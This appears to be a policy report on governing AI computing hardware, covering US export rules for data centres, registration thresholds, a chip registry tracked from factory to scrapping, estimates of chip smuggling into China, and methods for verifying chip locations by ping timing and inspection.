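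"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 758 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, so they would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A customer just under the limit could therefore train a respectable model but not a frontier one, at least with a single supplier.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Johor and is the operator's only customer from the listed countries. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the company rents another 500 at a linked site in Thailand, the total rises to 15.8 million, which is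 over it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest, and that they submit comments on how the rule adds up capacity by the time the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

The rule also applies long after the original sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, that change of use can require a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the first export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them, because BIS has removed the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit when BIS published the rule have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

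Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products in online shops and posts on social media, are exempt because BIS regards them as a smaller threat to national security. The exemption will be hard to police, because a customer could rent 5,000 chips supposedly for product recommendations and train a language model on them instead.

The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. American-headquartered buyers and companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt, but the exemption depends on the exporter's reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre hall in Johor, Malaysia, without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor generally needs one for eight H100s. The rule also tightened the checks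 on chip designers at foundries.

To comply, an operator has to know which of its chips serve which customers and who ultimately owns each customer, which is much the same information a registry would need. But the rule does not create a general list of data centres or their customers, so BIS cannot look up which operators are close to 12,000,000 TPP. It will have to learn of violations from licence applications, the new reports and its usual intelligence. With a registry of clusters above the same threshold, BIS would at least know which data centres are large enough to break the rule.

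### Training across several sites

A cluster threshold works only if a large training run needs its chips in one place. In an ordinary run, the chips constantly exchange results, which requires connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine results only occasionally, so much slower connections are enough. A developer could therefore split a run across sites to avoid a definition like the one in Executive Order 14110. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would together have exceeded the order's limit, but neither would have had to be reported.

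Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that a determined developer could train models above every compute limit now in law while keeping each site below every proposed registration threshold, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. His simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, and he acknowledges that his exact figures for the largest runs are uncertain, but the general result does not depend on them. The finding is also a criticism of his own institute's draft agreement, which set its threshold at 16 H100s partly to prevent this kind of training.

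Companies probably have little interest in the method today because it costs more than building one large data centre, which they can do legally. A ban or a strict limit would change that. The more a government restricts large training runs, the less it can rely on developers to put their chips in large clusters.

Lowering the threshold further would not solve the problem, since a developer could respond by using more and smaller sites. The linked-data-centre clause in the BIS rule is a better answer because it adds the sites together, but it depends on someone knowing about the link. If a customer rents from three unrelated companies and pools the capacity on its own, each company sees only its own share, and it is unclear whether the sites would count as linked.

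Rahman's main remedy is to track the chips themselves. Training across many sites wastes some computing power, so it takes more chips than the same run in one place. A registry that recorded most sales would show one buyer, or a group of related buyers, collecting far more hardware than any of its declared sites could hold. More sites also need more staff, any of whom might report the training run. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, which can smuggle chips or make their own.

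The registry would at first omit older chips. Developers can mix chip types in one training run, so they could use these unregistered chips alongside newer, registered ones. This gap would shrink as the old chips wore out, but that would take years. A government would therefore do well to require owners to declare large existing stocks when the registry begins.

His other remedy is to add a memory threshold to the speed threshold. A site can train a larger model if its chips have more memory, and chips differ a good deal in how much memory they have for their speed. A limit on speed alone therefore misses some sites that would be unusually useful in a distributed run. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds sixteen H100s in either speed or total memory (1,280 gigabytes, at 80 per chip). In his simulation, this rule forces an evader to run about five times as many sites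 for a model of the same quality, and makes a 10²⁵ FLOP model about 50 percent more expensive. That would not stop a government, but it gives inspectors and informants more sites to find.

BIS has already combined processing speed with memory in a rule for single chips. Its January 2026 policy on sales to China allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory, while Rahman's measure is the amount of memory, but regulators and manufacturers could easily use either because both figures are on the chip's data sheet.

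### How thresholds age

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips improve, including the 16-chip one. By Rahman's figures, a chip of Nvidia's GB200 generation is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and has 192 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight such chips is about as fast as 18 H100s and has over 1,500 gigabytes, so it crosses both of his proposed thresholds. He describes the burden as low because ordinary research servers stay below them. A server with eight H100s does, but a university that replaced it with the newer model would have to register.

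It also takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the BIS threshold. Twelve million TPP is 758 H100s but only about 333 chips of the GB200 generation, which fit into five racks. Rahman estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much performance as it did the year before. On his assumptions, sixteen H100s cost about $800,000, including the servers and networking around them. If the trend continues, the same performance will cost about $170,000 in five years, which many small companies will be able to afford.

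A power threshold, by contrast, becomes less strict as chips become more efficient. Eight racks of GB200 chips draw roughly a megawatt and have the speed of about 1,300 H100s, compared with 784 for a megawatt of H100 servers. The number of sites above the threshold stays more stable, but each site below it can do more computing.

An owner could reasonably ask the government to raise a speed threshold to keep up with these hardware changes, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Rahman cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. Sixteen H100s will then be able to train it in under seven months instead of five years, so an unchanged threshold will no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

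If the government raises the registration threshold to spare universities, more capable models can be trained unnoticed, but if it lowers the threshold to keep up with more efficient algorithms, it must handle thousands more owners who do not intend to train such models. A registry of individual chips avoids part of this problem because the government can record a chip without judging how dangerous its owner is. It can then change the threshold for inspections or detailed reports each year and already know who is above it. With a registry of clusters, the government must first find the previously exempt owners whenever it lowers the threshold.

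### Exempting small owners

One argument for exempting small owners is that they can do little training with their hardware. A laboratory with four H100s would need about twenty years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Requiring quarterly reports from thousands of such laboratories would take up their time and give the government almost no information about frontier AI. It would also add thousands of addresses to keep current, and errors in those entries would make more important errors harder to notice.

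Privacy is a separate objection. A complete registry would list the names and addresses of private people who own computers, including journalists, activists and researchers whom a government might have other reasons to watch. Thieves could also use a leaked list to find H100s, which cost about $25,000 each. These risks are easier to justify for a company with 10,000 chips, because its building is visible and its purchases are often already public.

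American regulators have accepted the argument before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP of imported chips, or roughly 50,000 high-end processors, according to Perkins Coie. It exempted small sales of computing power to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The limit was 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but the exemption shows that even officials writing a very broad chip control saw little value in tracking every small order.

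A registry for domestic oversight can exempt more hardware than one that supports an agreement between rival states, because a company is unlikely to assemble a frontier cluster from hundreds of small purchases. Rival states have to assume that a government might do this through front companies. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors could in principle exclude sites with few AI chips, but may have to monitor even relatively small sites if the parties have agreed to ban large training runs.

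A government could exempt small owners from most duties while still recording their chips. The factory would register each data-centre chip and the seller would report the sale. An owner with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents would only have to report if it sold, lost or scrapped a chip. It would not face routine inspections, location checks or questions about use, and the registry could keep the owner's name sealed unless an investigator obtained a court order. The threshold should apply to the combined holdings of all companies with the same ultimate parent, as the BIS rule does for customers. Otherwise a company could divide 1,000 H100s among a hundred subsidiaries, and each would be exempt because it held only ten.

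## Recording each chip from factory to scrapping

Once a government has decided which hardware to register, it needs a way to keep each entry correct as the chip changes hands. The goal is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held the chip from manufacture to scrapping.

### The life of an entry

A chip's registry entry begins at the packaging plant, where the manufacturer gives the finished chip an identifier. A printed serial number is cheap, but anyone can scrape it off or copy it onto another chip. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is much harder to copy. An inspector can send the chip a random number to sign with the key, then check the signature, which no other chip can produce. The key should be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because an owner could unsolder a separate security chip and attach it to something else. A registry can still start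 with printed numbers and add keys as new generations of chips come out.

For an H100, Nvidia would then report the first buyer, usually a server manufacturer. That manufacturer would report which eight chips it had put in which machine. Each later seller would name its buyer, until the cloud company in Johor reported where and when it had installed the server. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed much the same system, in which anyone who exported, re-exported or transferred advanced chips would tell BIS their models and serial numbers, the end user and the building meant to house them. US exporters had a similar duty for some high-performance computers from 1996, but it is no longer in use.

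Remote location checks cannot replace these early reports. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a check that times a chip's replies reveals little while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Until someone installs the server, the paperwork may be the only evidence of the chip's location.

Both the seller and the buyer should report a resale. If the seller alone could change the registered owner, it could keep the chips and claim to have sold them to a company abroad. Requiring the buyer's confirmation makes this fraud harder, and a buyer whose chips are running can also prove possession by having them sign a message. A reseller that never opens the boxes cannot do this, so two matching reports must be enough at that stage.

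The deadline for these reports affects how many entries are out of date. If 100,000 registered chips change hands each year and companies have a month to report, about 8,000 entries may list the wrong owner at any time. A one-week deadline would cut that to about 2,000.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes the longer deadline, one month, in a plan that BIS could carry out with its existing budget and powers. Whoever started a transaction would have to report it only if it involved more than 100 items and a foreign party or place. The items belong to an export category that includes whole servers, so a company could apparently sell 100 eight-chip servers, or 800 H100s, without reporting the sale. Smugglers could also stay under the limit by using several buyers. In the IAPS report's model of small-scale smuggling, a typical shell company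 buys only about 100 chips a year. To catch this, a registry would have to add up sales to related buyers or cover every sale, which would mean more paperwork.

An owner would also report moving a chip to another site without selling it. Renting out a chip does not change its owner, so the entry should list the operator separately. The cloud company should keep the names of its customers in its own records, which an investigator can request.

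A registry should track chips that fail as carefully as chips that change owners. A chip returned under warranty should keep its entry, marked as under repair, and its replacement should get a new one. When a chip is scrapped, the owner and the recycler would both report the serial number and the date. Without the recycler's report, an owner could report working chips as scrapped and then sell them. A lost or stolen chip should stay in the registry, marked as missing, so that anyone who finds it can trace its last owner.

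| Field | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, chip type, date made | Packaging company or designer | After final testing |
| Server serial number | Server manufacturer | At assembly |
| Legal owner and ultimate parent | Buyer, confirmed by seller | At each sale |
| Export licence, if any | Exporter | Before shipment |
| Operator, site and installation date | Operator | At installation and after each move |
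| Status: in stock, in transit, in use, under repair, missing, scrapped or exempt | Current holder | At each change |
| Last check, its method and result | Inspector or location service | After each check |

The registry's keeper would add each new owner below the previous one and never overwrite any old value, because an investigator who finds a chip in Shenzhen needs to know everyone who held it earlier.

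Large vendors already use software to track the sales and distribution of each product, which reduces the work of recording chips. The 2023 IAPS report estimated that reporting, together with random inspections, would occupy about one full-time employee at each exporting company. Small distributors have fewer sales to report and could fill in a form by hand.

### Who keeps the registry

A national agency could start soonest, because it can order companies to report. Convergence Analysis, a research group, evaluated a US registration policy in 2024 and proposed giving the job to BIS. It concluded that only two or three American vendors would need to register new chips, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips sold to others. Tracking those chips abroad would be much harder. The group found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale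 between them. BIS would need a large expansion of the foreign direct product rule, backed by the threat of cutting companies off from American supplies, and allies would probably object to the surveillance. A president could order BIS to set up the registry but would need Congress to pay for more staff. BIS was already short of staff in 2025, when, according to CNAS, a single export control officer was covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

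The chip designers could keep these records with less preparation, since they know their products and their first buyers. But Nvidia would be reporting on its own customers, and evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia could lead BIS to restrict sales there. CNAS argues that current law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, because penalties depend partly on whether a violation was wilful or negligent. Separate lists kept by Nvidia, AMD and Google would also have to be merged before anyone could see how much computing power a single owner had.

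A certified third party would have less of a conflict of interest. The United States already uses third parties to check some chip exports. Under its 2026 licensing terms for Nvidia's H200 chips, a qualified laboratory must review every shipment to China before export, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the recipient. A registry company could work under similar terms. BIS would audit it and could withdraw its certificate, which would reassure American officials but probably not Chinese ones.

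If rival states are to rely on the same record, an international body is the natural choice to keep it. This could be a non-profit that takes reports directly from manufacturers and owners worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes a global registry in its plan for a "pause button" that could halt dangerous training runs worldwide. But a non-profit cannot fine resellers or search their warehouses, so national authorities would still have to enforce the duty to report.

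The most practical arrangement is probably a set of national registers that use the same identifiers and fields. BIS could begin with American exports, Malaysia could keep the entries for chips in Johor, and an international body could later compare the registers to find chips that one country recorded as exported but no other recorded as received. That comparison would take far more work if each country invented its own format first.

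### Who answers for a chip after several resales

Suppose that Nvidia sells a chip to a server manufacturer, and the chip is then resold to a distributor in Singapore, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, and finally a cloud company in Johor. Two years later the chip is missing. If each seller keeps track of only its own buyer, an investigator has to question four firms in turn, and cannot trace the chip any further if the reseller has closed.

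*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one central party responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking its location and reporting when it is elsewhere. That party, which could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party, would remain responsible after the chip was sold. CSET's main reason is that a reseller that has sold a chip to a smuggler is unlikely to report it missing. CSET also recommends that a BIS-certified third party operate the computers that carry out the checks, even if the designers are responsible for reporting the results.

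The recommendation assigns the duty to notice and report a problem, but it should not excuse the company that caused the problem. The last recorded owner should still have to explain what happened to the chip. Otherwise the reseller could take less care because Nvidia has a duty to report. The central party also depends on the reseller for the chip's new address, so it can notice and report problems only if every sale includes a duty to send it that address. Exporters could write that duty into their sales contracts and require each buyer to include it when reselling.

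### Who may see the entries

Publishing the whole registry would let journalists and researchers look for errors and make it harder for an official to remove an entry quietly. But it would also increase the risk of theft and give each AI developer a good estimate of what its competitors could train. States would object most to listing military computers, and an agency that expects its addresses to appear online has a strong reason to keep its chips out of the registry.

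Most users of a registry need much less than the full list. Someone buying a second-hand server needs only a yes or no from the registry's keeper on whether its chips are missing or belong to someone else. BIS or its counterpart needs full entries for the chips under its authority. A foreign government may accept national totals by chip type, plus the right to see particular entries when it has evidence of a violation. The public could see totals large enough to conceal individual owners.

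Secrecy makes it easier for a government to rewrite its own records before an inspection. To prevent this, the keeper could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the registry each month, which is a short string of characters calculated from all the entries. Changing even one address would change the string. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries, but if inspectors later see the full list for March, they can recalculate the string and confirm that nobody has edited the list since, although they cannot tell whether the entries were true in March.

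### Penalties

Reporting duties achieve little if breaking them is cheaper than complying. Under the CNAS plan, failing to report would violate US export regulations, so BIS could fine the company or put it on the Entity List, which restricts the American technology it can buy. In 2023, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million under these regulations over sales to Huawei.

Fines do not deter a shell company that its owners plan to abandon. According to CNAS, smugglers can set one up within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. The law should therefore also hold liable the people behind the company and any seller that ignored obvious warning signs. A false registry entry should be an offence in itself, so that prosecutors could charge whoever signed it without having to prove that the chips had reached China.

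Most errors will be innocent, and a university that forgets to report a move should get a reminder. A refundable deposit would encourage such owners to keep their entries current. If the first buyer of a $25,000 H100 paid a deposit of 5 percent, or $1,250, the keeper could return $250 a year to the registered owner at the time. Unclaimed deposits would show which entries were out of date. Deposits would do little to stop smuggling, because $1,250 is small compared with what smuggled chips can sell for. One reported order of about 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company was worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip.

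Reports from insiders may be more useful than fines or deposits. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Ten percent of a $200 million fine would be $20 million, a strong incentive for a warehouse manager to report that servers never arrived.

### Chips sold before the registry began

The stock of older, unregistered chips is very large. Figures Epoch AI published in April 2026 imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

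Scher and Thiergart's general approach is to establish where existing chips are on a starting date, through owners' declarations and physical inspections, and to monitor them from then on. Investigators can check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. If the records show 10,000 chips going to Malaysian distributors and owners declare 9,200 of them, investigators have the serial numbers of the 800 undeclared chips and can start with the distributor that handled most of them.

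The government could encourage honest declarations by offering an amnesty that gives owners, say, six months to register old chips without a penalty for missing paperwork. Chips that someone diverted before the present owner bought them are harder to deal with. Full forgiveness would reward the smuggler, but the threat of confiscation would keep good-faith buyers from coming forward. A reasonable compromise is to let such a buyer keep the chips if it names its supplier, and to exclude the supplier from the amnesty. The amnesty would not bring in chips already in China, whose owners have nothing to gain by declaring them to BIS.

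Old chips become less important as the world's computing capacity grows. If that capacity doubled every year, today's entire stock would be an eighth of the total after three years, even if every old chip still worked. If the amnesty had brought in 90 percent of that stock, the unregistered chips would be just over 1 percent of the total.

Whether that is small enough depends on what the registry is for. A hidden stock of 50,000 H100s that loses a tenth of its chips to failure each year would take more than four years to fall below the 32,000 needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ninety days. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Rahman cites, the chips that survive after four years could train a model that would take over 2 million H100s today. Old chips therefore soon stop mattering to a government that wants to know who can build the world's best model, but they can remain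 a concern for much longer if it wants to prevent models above a fixed level of danger. Dropping old chip types from the registry after a set number of years suits only the first aim.

### A balance sheet for a million chips

The keeper can test the registry as a whole by comparing the number of chips made with the number the registry accounts for. If factories have reported one million H100s, the registry should account for all one million.

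| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| Registered to a current owner | 930,000 |
| Scrapped | 20,000 |
| Exempt | 10,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 40,000 |

Even if a registry explains 96 percent of the chips, which looks good by most administrative standards, the 40,000 missing H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days if someone ran them together at 40 percent utilisation. That is above the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. Each H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at full speed, and ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 40,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations.

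The missing chips are probably not all in one place, and many may only appear to be missing because of typing errors, late reports or boxes forgotten in a warehouse. If their records show that the gap is spread evenly over hundreds of sellers, carelessness is the likely cause, but if 30,000 of the 40,000 passed through two distributors, the keeper should call an investigator. The keeper should also draw up a separate balance for each chip type, because a surplus of old chips in one country's records could otherwise hide a shortage of new ones.

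A small gap does not prove that the registry is accurate, because the balance reveals only chips that have dropped out of the records. A smuggler who keeps filing reports leaves no gap. If 5 percent of the 930,000 registered chips were registered under false owners, that would be another 46,500 chips, more than the number missing from the records. The keeper can find those only by checking entries against the hardware.

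### How many chips are being diverted

Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 appears to come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That study's central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent probability that the number lies between 211,000 and 1,086,000. Many were newer and faster than the H100, so their combined computing power equals that of about 660,000 H100s. This is roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

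Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate sales channels. Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The researchers reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light, with 25 percent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

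The second simulation starts with the Chinese black market. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers, which brought the total to about 700,000 chips. They combined the two simulations to produce the final estimate.

Much of the uncertainty about how many chips have been diverted comes from the detection rate. If investigators have found 100,000 diverted chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. The available evidence is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

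Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI's model of the black market draws heavily on the CNAS model. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also used the CNAS figure as a starting point for 2025. The agreement among these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than three separate counts would be. The estimates also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since those chips never enter China.

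Direct documentary evidence covers only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of what the larger estimates imply. A registry would give investigators a list of missing serial numbers to work from, so they would rely less on guessing how many cases they had missed, though it still would not give an exact count of smuggled chips.

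### Signs that the records are wrong

Serial numbers are the simplest thing to compare. If the same number appears in two places, at least one label or report is false. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee that smugglers who had already sent their Supermicro servers to China learned of an inspection, copied the servers' serial numbers and attached them to other machines. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro over an alleged scheme that used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. A registry that links each server to its eight chips makes this kind of deception harder, because an inspector can open the machine and check the chips' numbers too.

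The two sides of a trade may also report it differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Serial numbers would help investigators identify the shipments that caused the gap.

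Scrapping rates are harder to judge. Suppose owners normally scrap 2 percent of a certain chip each year. An owner of 5,000 should then lose about 100, and would rarely lose more than 130 by chance. If the owner reports 600, a flood or a faulty batch may be the cause, but the keeper should ask to see the remains. Very low rates are suspicious too. A company that has run thousands of chips for three years without reporting a failure has probably stopped updating its entries or no longer has the chips.

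Some chip owners are shell companies. In the $120 million order that CNAS describes, based on reporting by The Information, a broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented data-centre space so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the chips if they came. The chips went to China some weeks later. A registry entry made during those weeks would have had a real address and correct serial numbers. Stricter questions about customers do not fully solve this problem. Current US licences for chip sales to China require companies to document downstream users, but shell companies can still hide who benefits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

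A paper owner may still be detectable if it buys more chips than it could use. The 2,400 H100s in that order would fill 300 servers and draw about 3 megawatts before cooling, so a tenant with a half-megawatt contract could not have run them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the company receiving the servers had nowhere to store or use so many. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000, and nobody has shown that they went to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may include people with ties to the Chinese state. If a registry had existed, its keeper could have asked Megaspeed to account for those chips by serial number.

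## Checking that registered chips are where the record says

The registry's keeper can check a chip's recorded location by timing a signal to the chip, which is easy enough to repeat every day but gives only a rough location. The keeper can also send someone to look at the chip, which takes longer but usually establishes whether the record is correct.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, carries out the check in four steps:

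1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip produced it.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

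The number has to be random. Otherwise the owner could have the chip sign replies in advance and leave them on a computer near the landmark.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of the H100s in Johor after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. The lower limit holds only if the whole route is ordinary fibre, because radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the reply rules out China under either limit.

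The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, routers hold data in queues and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. An owner can also slow the reply deliberately, which makes the chip look farther away, but nobody can make a reply arrive faster than light could carry it. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still inside it. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or the network may be busy.

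A second landmark narrows the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of that city even at the speed of light. The circle around Singapore included Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City, but the new circle excludes both. It still includes Singapore and a good part of Sumatra. More landmarks also keep the system working if one fails, but they have to be reasonably close to the chip, since a landmark in Frankfurt, 10,000 km away, would add almost nothing.

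Even a dense network of landmarks cannot identify the building a chip is in. A 2024 report for IAPS by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne put the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the network. CSET put it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Central Singapore is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru, so a ping might not show that the cloud company had moved its server across the border. A ping also cannot identify the chip's user, because the reply takes the same time whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer.

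Brass and Aarne thought that showing a chip is not in a forbidden country is fairly easy and probably worth doing as soon as possible. Locating a chip precisely enough for every other purpose is harder, and they left several problems open. A registry's task is between the two in difficulty, because the keeper already has an address and only needs to check whether the chip's response time is consistent with it. The keeper can also compare that time with earlier ones. If an H100 has responded in 3 milliseconds for a year and suddenly takes 9, either the data centre has changed its network or someone has moved the chip, and the owner should be able to explain which.

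Some chips will not respond. They may be in storage, under repair, or in a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet for security. If half a percent of a million registered chips failed to respond on a given day, the keeper would have 5,000 cases, far too many to investigate. Most would probably respond within about a week. The registry needs a rule for the rest, such as a visit to any chip that has not responded for thirty days without an approved reason.

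### Inspecting a sample

An inspector can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of every one. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5 percent missing, 59 checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or just over 95 percent, of finding at least one missing chip.

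| Share of chips missing | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the registry. An inspectorate needs 299 checks to detect that 1 percent of chips are missing, whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, which makes sampling attractive for a large registry. But the number rises quickly as the missing share gets smaller. About 32,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ninety days, and they would be only 0.16 percent of a world stock of 20 million. An inspectorate would need about 1,900 checks to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that they were gone.

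The formula also holds only if inspectors choose each chip independently, which is expensive because chips are spread over many sites. Suppose a registry covers 100 data centres with 1,000 chips each, and one of them has secretly sold all of its chips. Inspectors who pick 299 chips at random from the whole list will visit almost every site and have a 95 percent chance of discovering the sale. If they save on travel by checking 30 chips at each of ten sites, they check about as many chips but have only a 10 percent chance of discovering it.

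An inspector who finds one missing chip also learns little about how many others are missing. If three chips out of 299 are missing, the best estimate is 1 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 percent. The three chips may also just be in another room awaiting repair. The inspector should first get an explanation, then take a larger sample from the same owner and its suppliers.

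The longer the notice before an inspection, the more time an owner has to hide missing chips. A company that has sold its chips could borrow others or relabel different machines, as smugglers did with Supermicro servers before an inspection. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so two people with a van can move several in a night. Inspectors can make this much harder by announcing the site only a few hours ahead and revealing the serial numbers when they arrive. If an owner has two sites within driving distance, inspectors should visit both on the same day so that the same chips can't be counted twice.

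Operators can reasonably want some notice, because they may need to escort visitors past other customers' machines, and opening a server can interrupt a training run that costs thousands of dollars an hour. A few hours' notice is enough. Abroad, the host government also has to agree to the visit, and if it insists on weeks of warning, it can make the inspection nearly worthless.

### CSET's comparison of methods

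Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the most thorough comparison so far in their CSET report. They judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chip | Cost rises with the number of chips |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts a chip to the inspector | Shows who controls the chip, but not where it was |
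| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | The owner controls what the camera sees |
| Inventory management tools | The owner's software lists its machines | The owner controls the software |
| Geolocation | Satellites, nearby networks or pings give a position | Satellite and network data are easy to fake, and pings are imprecise |

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The methods that failed include the more precise ways of locating a chip. According to IAPS, satellite positioning is usually accurate to within 100 metres, and positioning by nearby phone masts or wireless routers to within 500. But satellite signals are weak inside a data centre, and an owner can cheaply fake the signals or reports that both methods depend on.

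The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on a single favorable assumption, but weaker evidence of how well pings would work against real smugglers, because the scenarios could all share the same mistake. Chips per dollar also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence each method produces. An inspector who finds an empty rack has nearly proved a violation, while a late reply to a ping is only a reason to investigate.

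CSET therefore recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to follow them up. If 1 percent of registered chips have been diverted, inspectors choosing chips at random would need about 100 visits to find each diverted chip. If pings can pick out a group in which one chip in five has been diverted, inspectors would need about five. The cost of pinging each chip would also fall as the number of chips rose, because one landmark can check every chip in its region.

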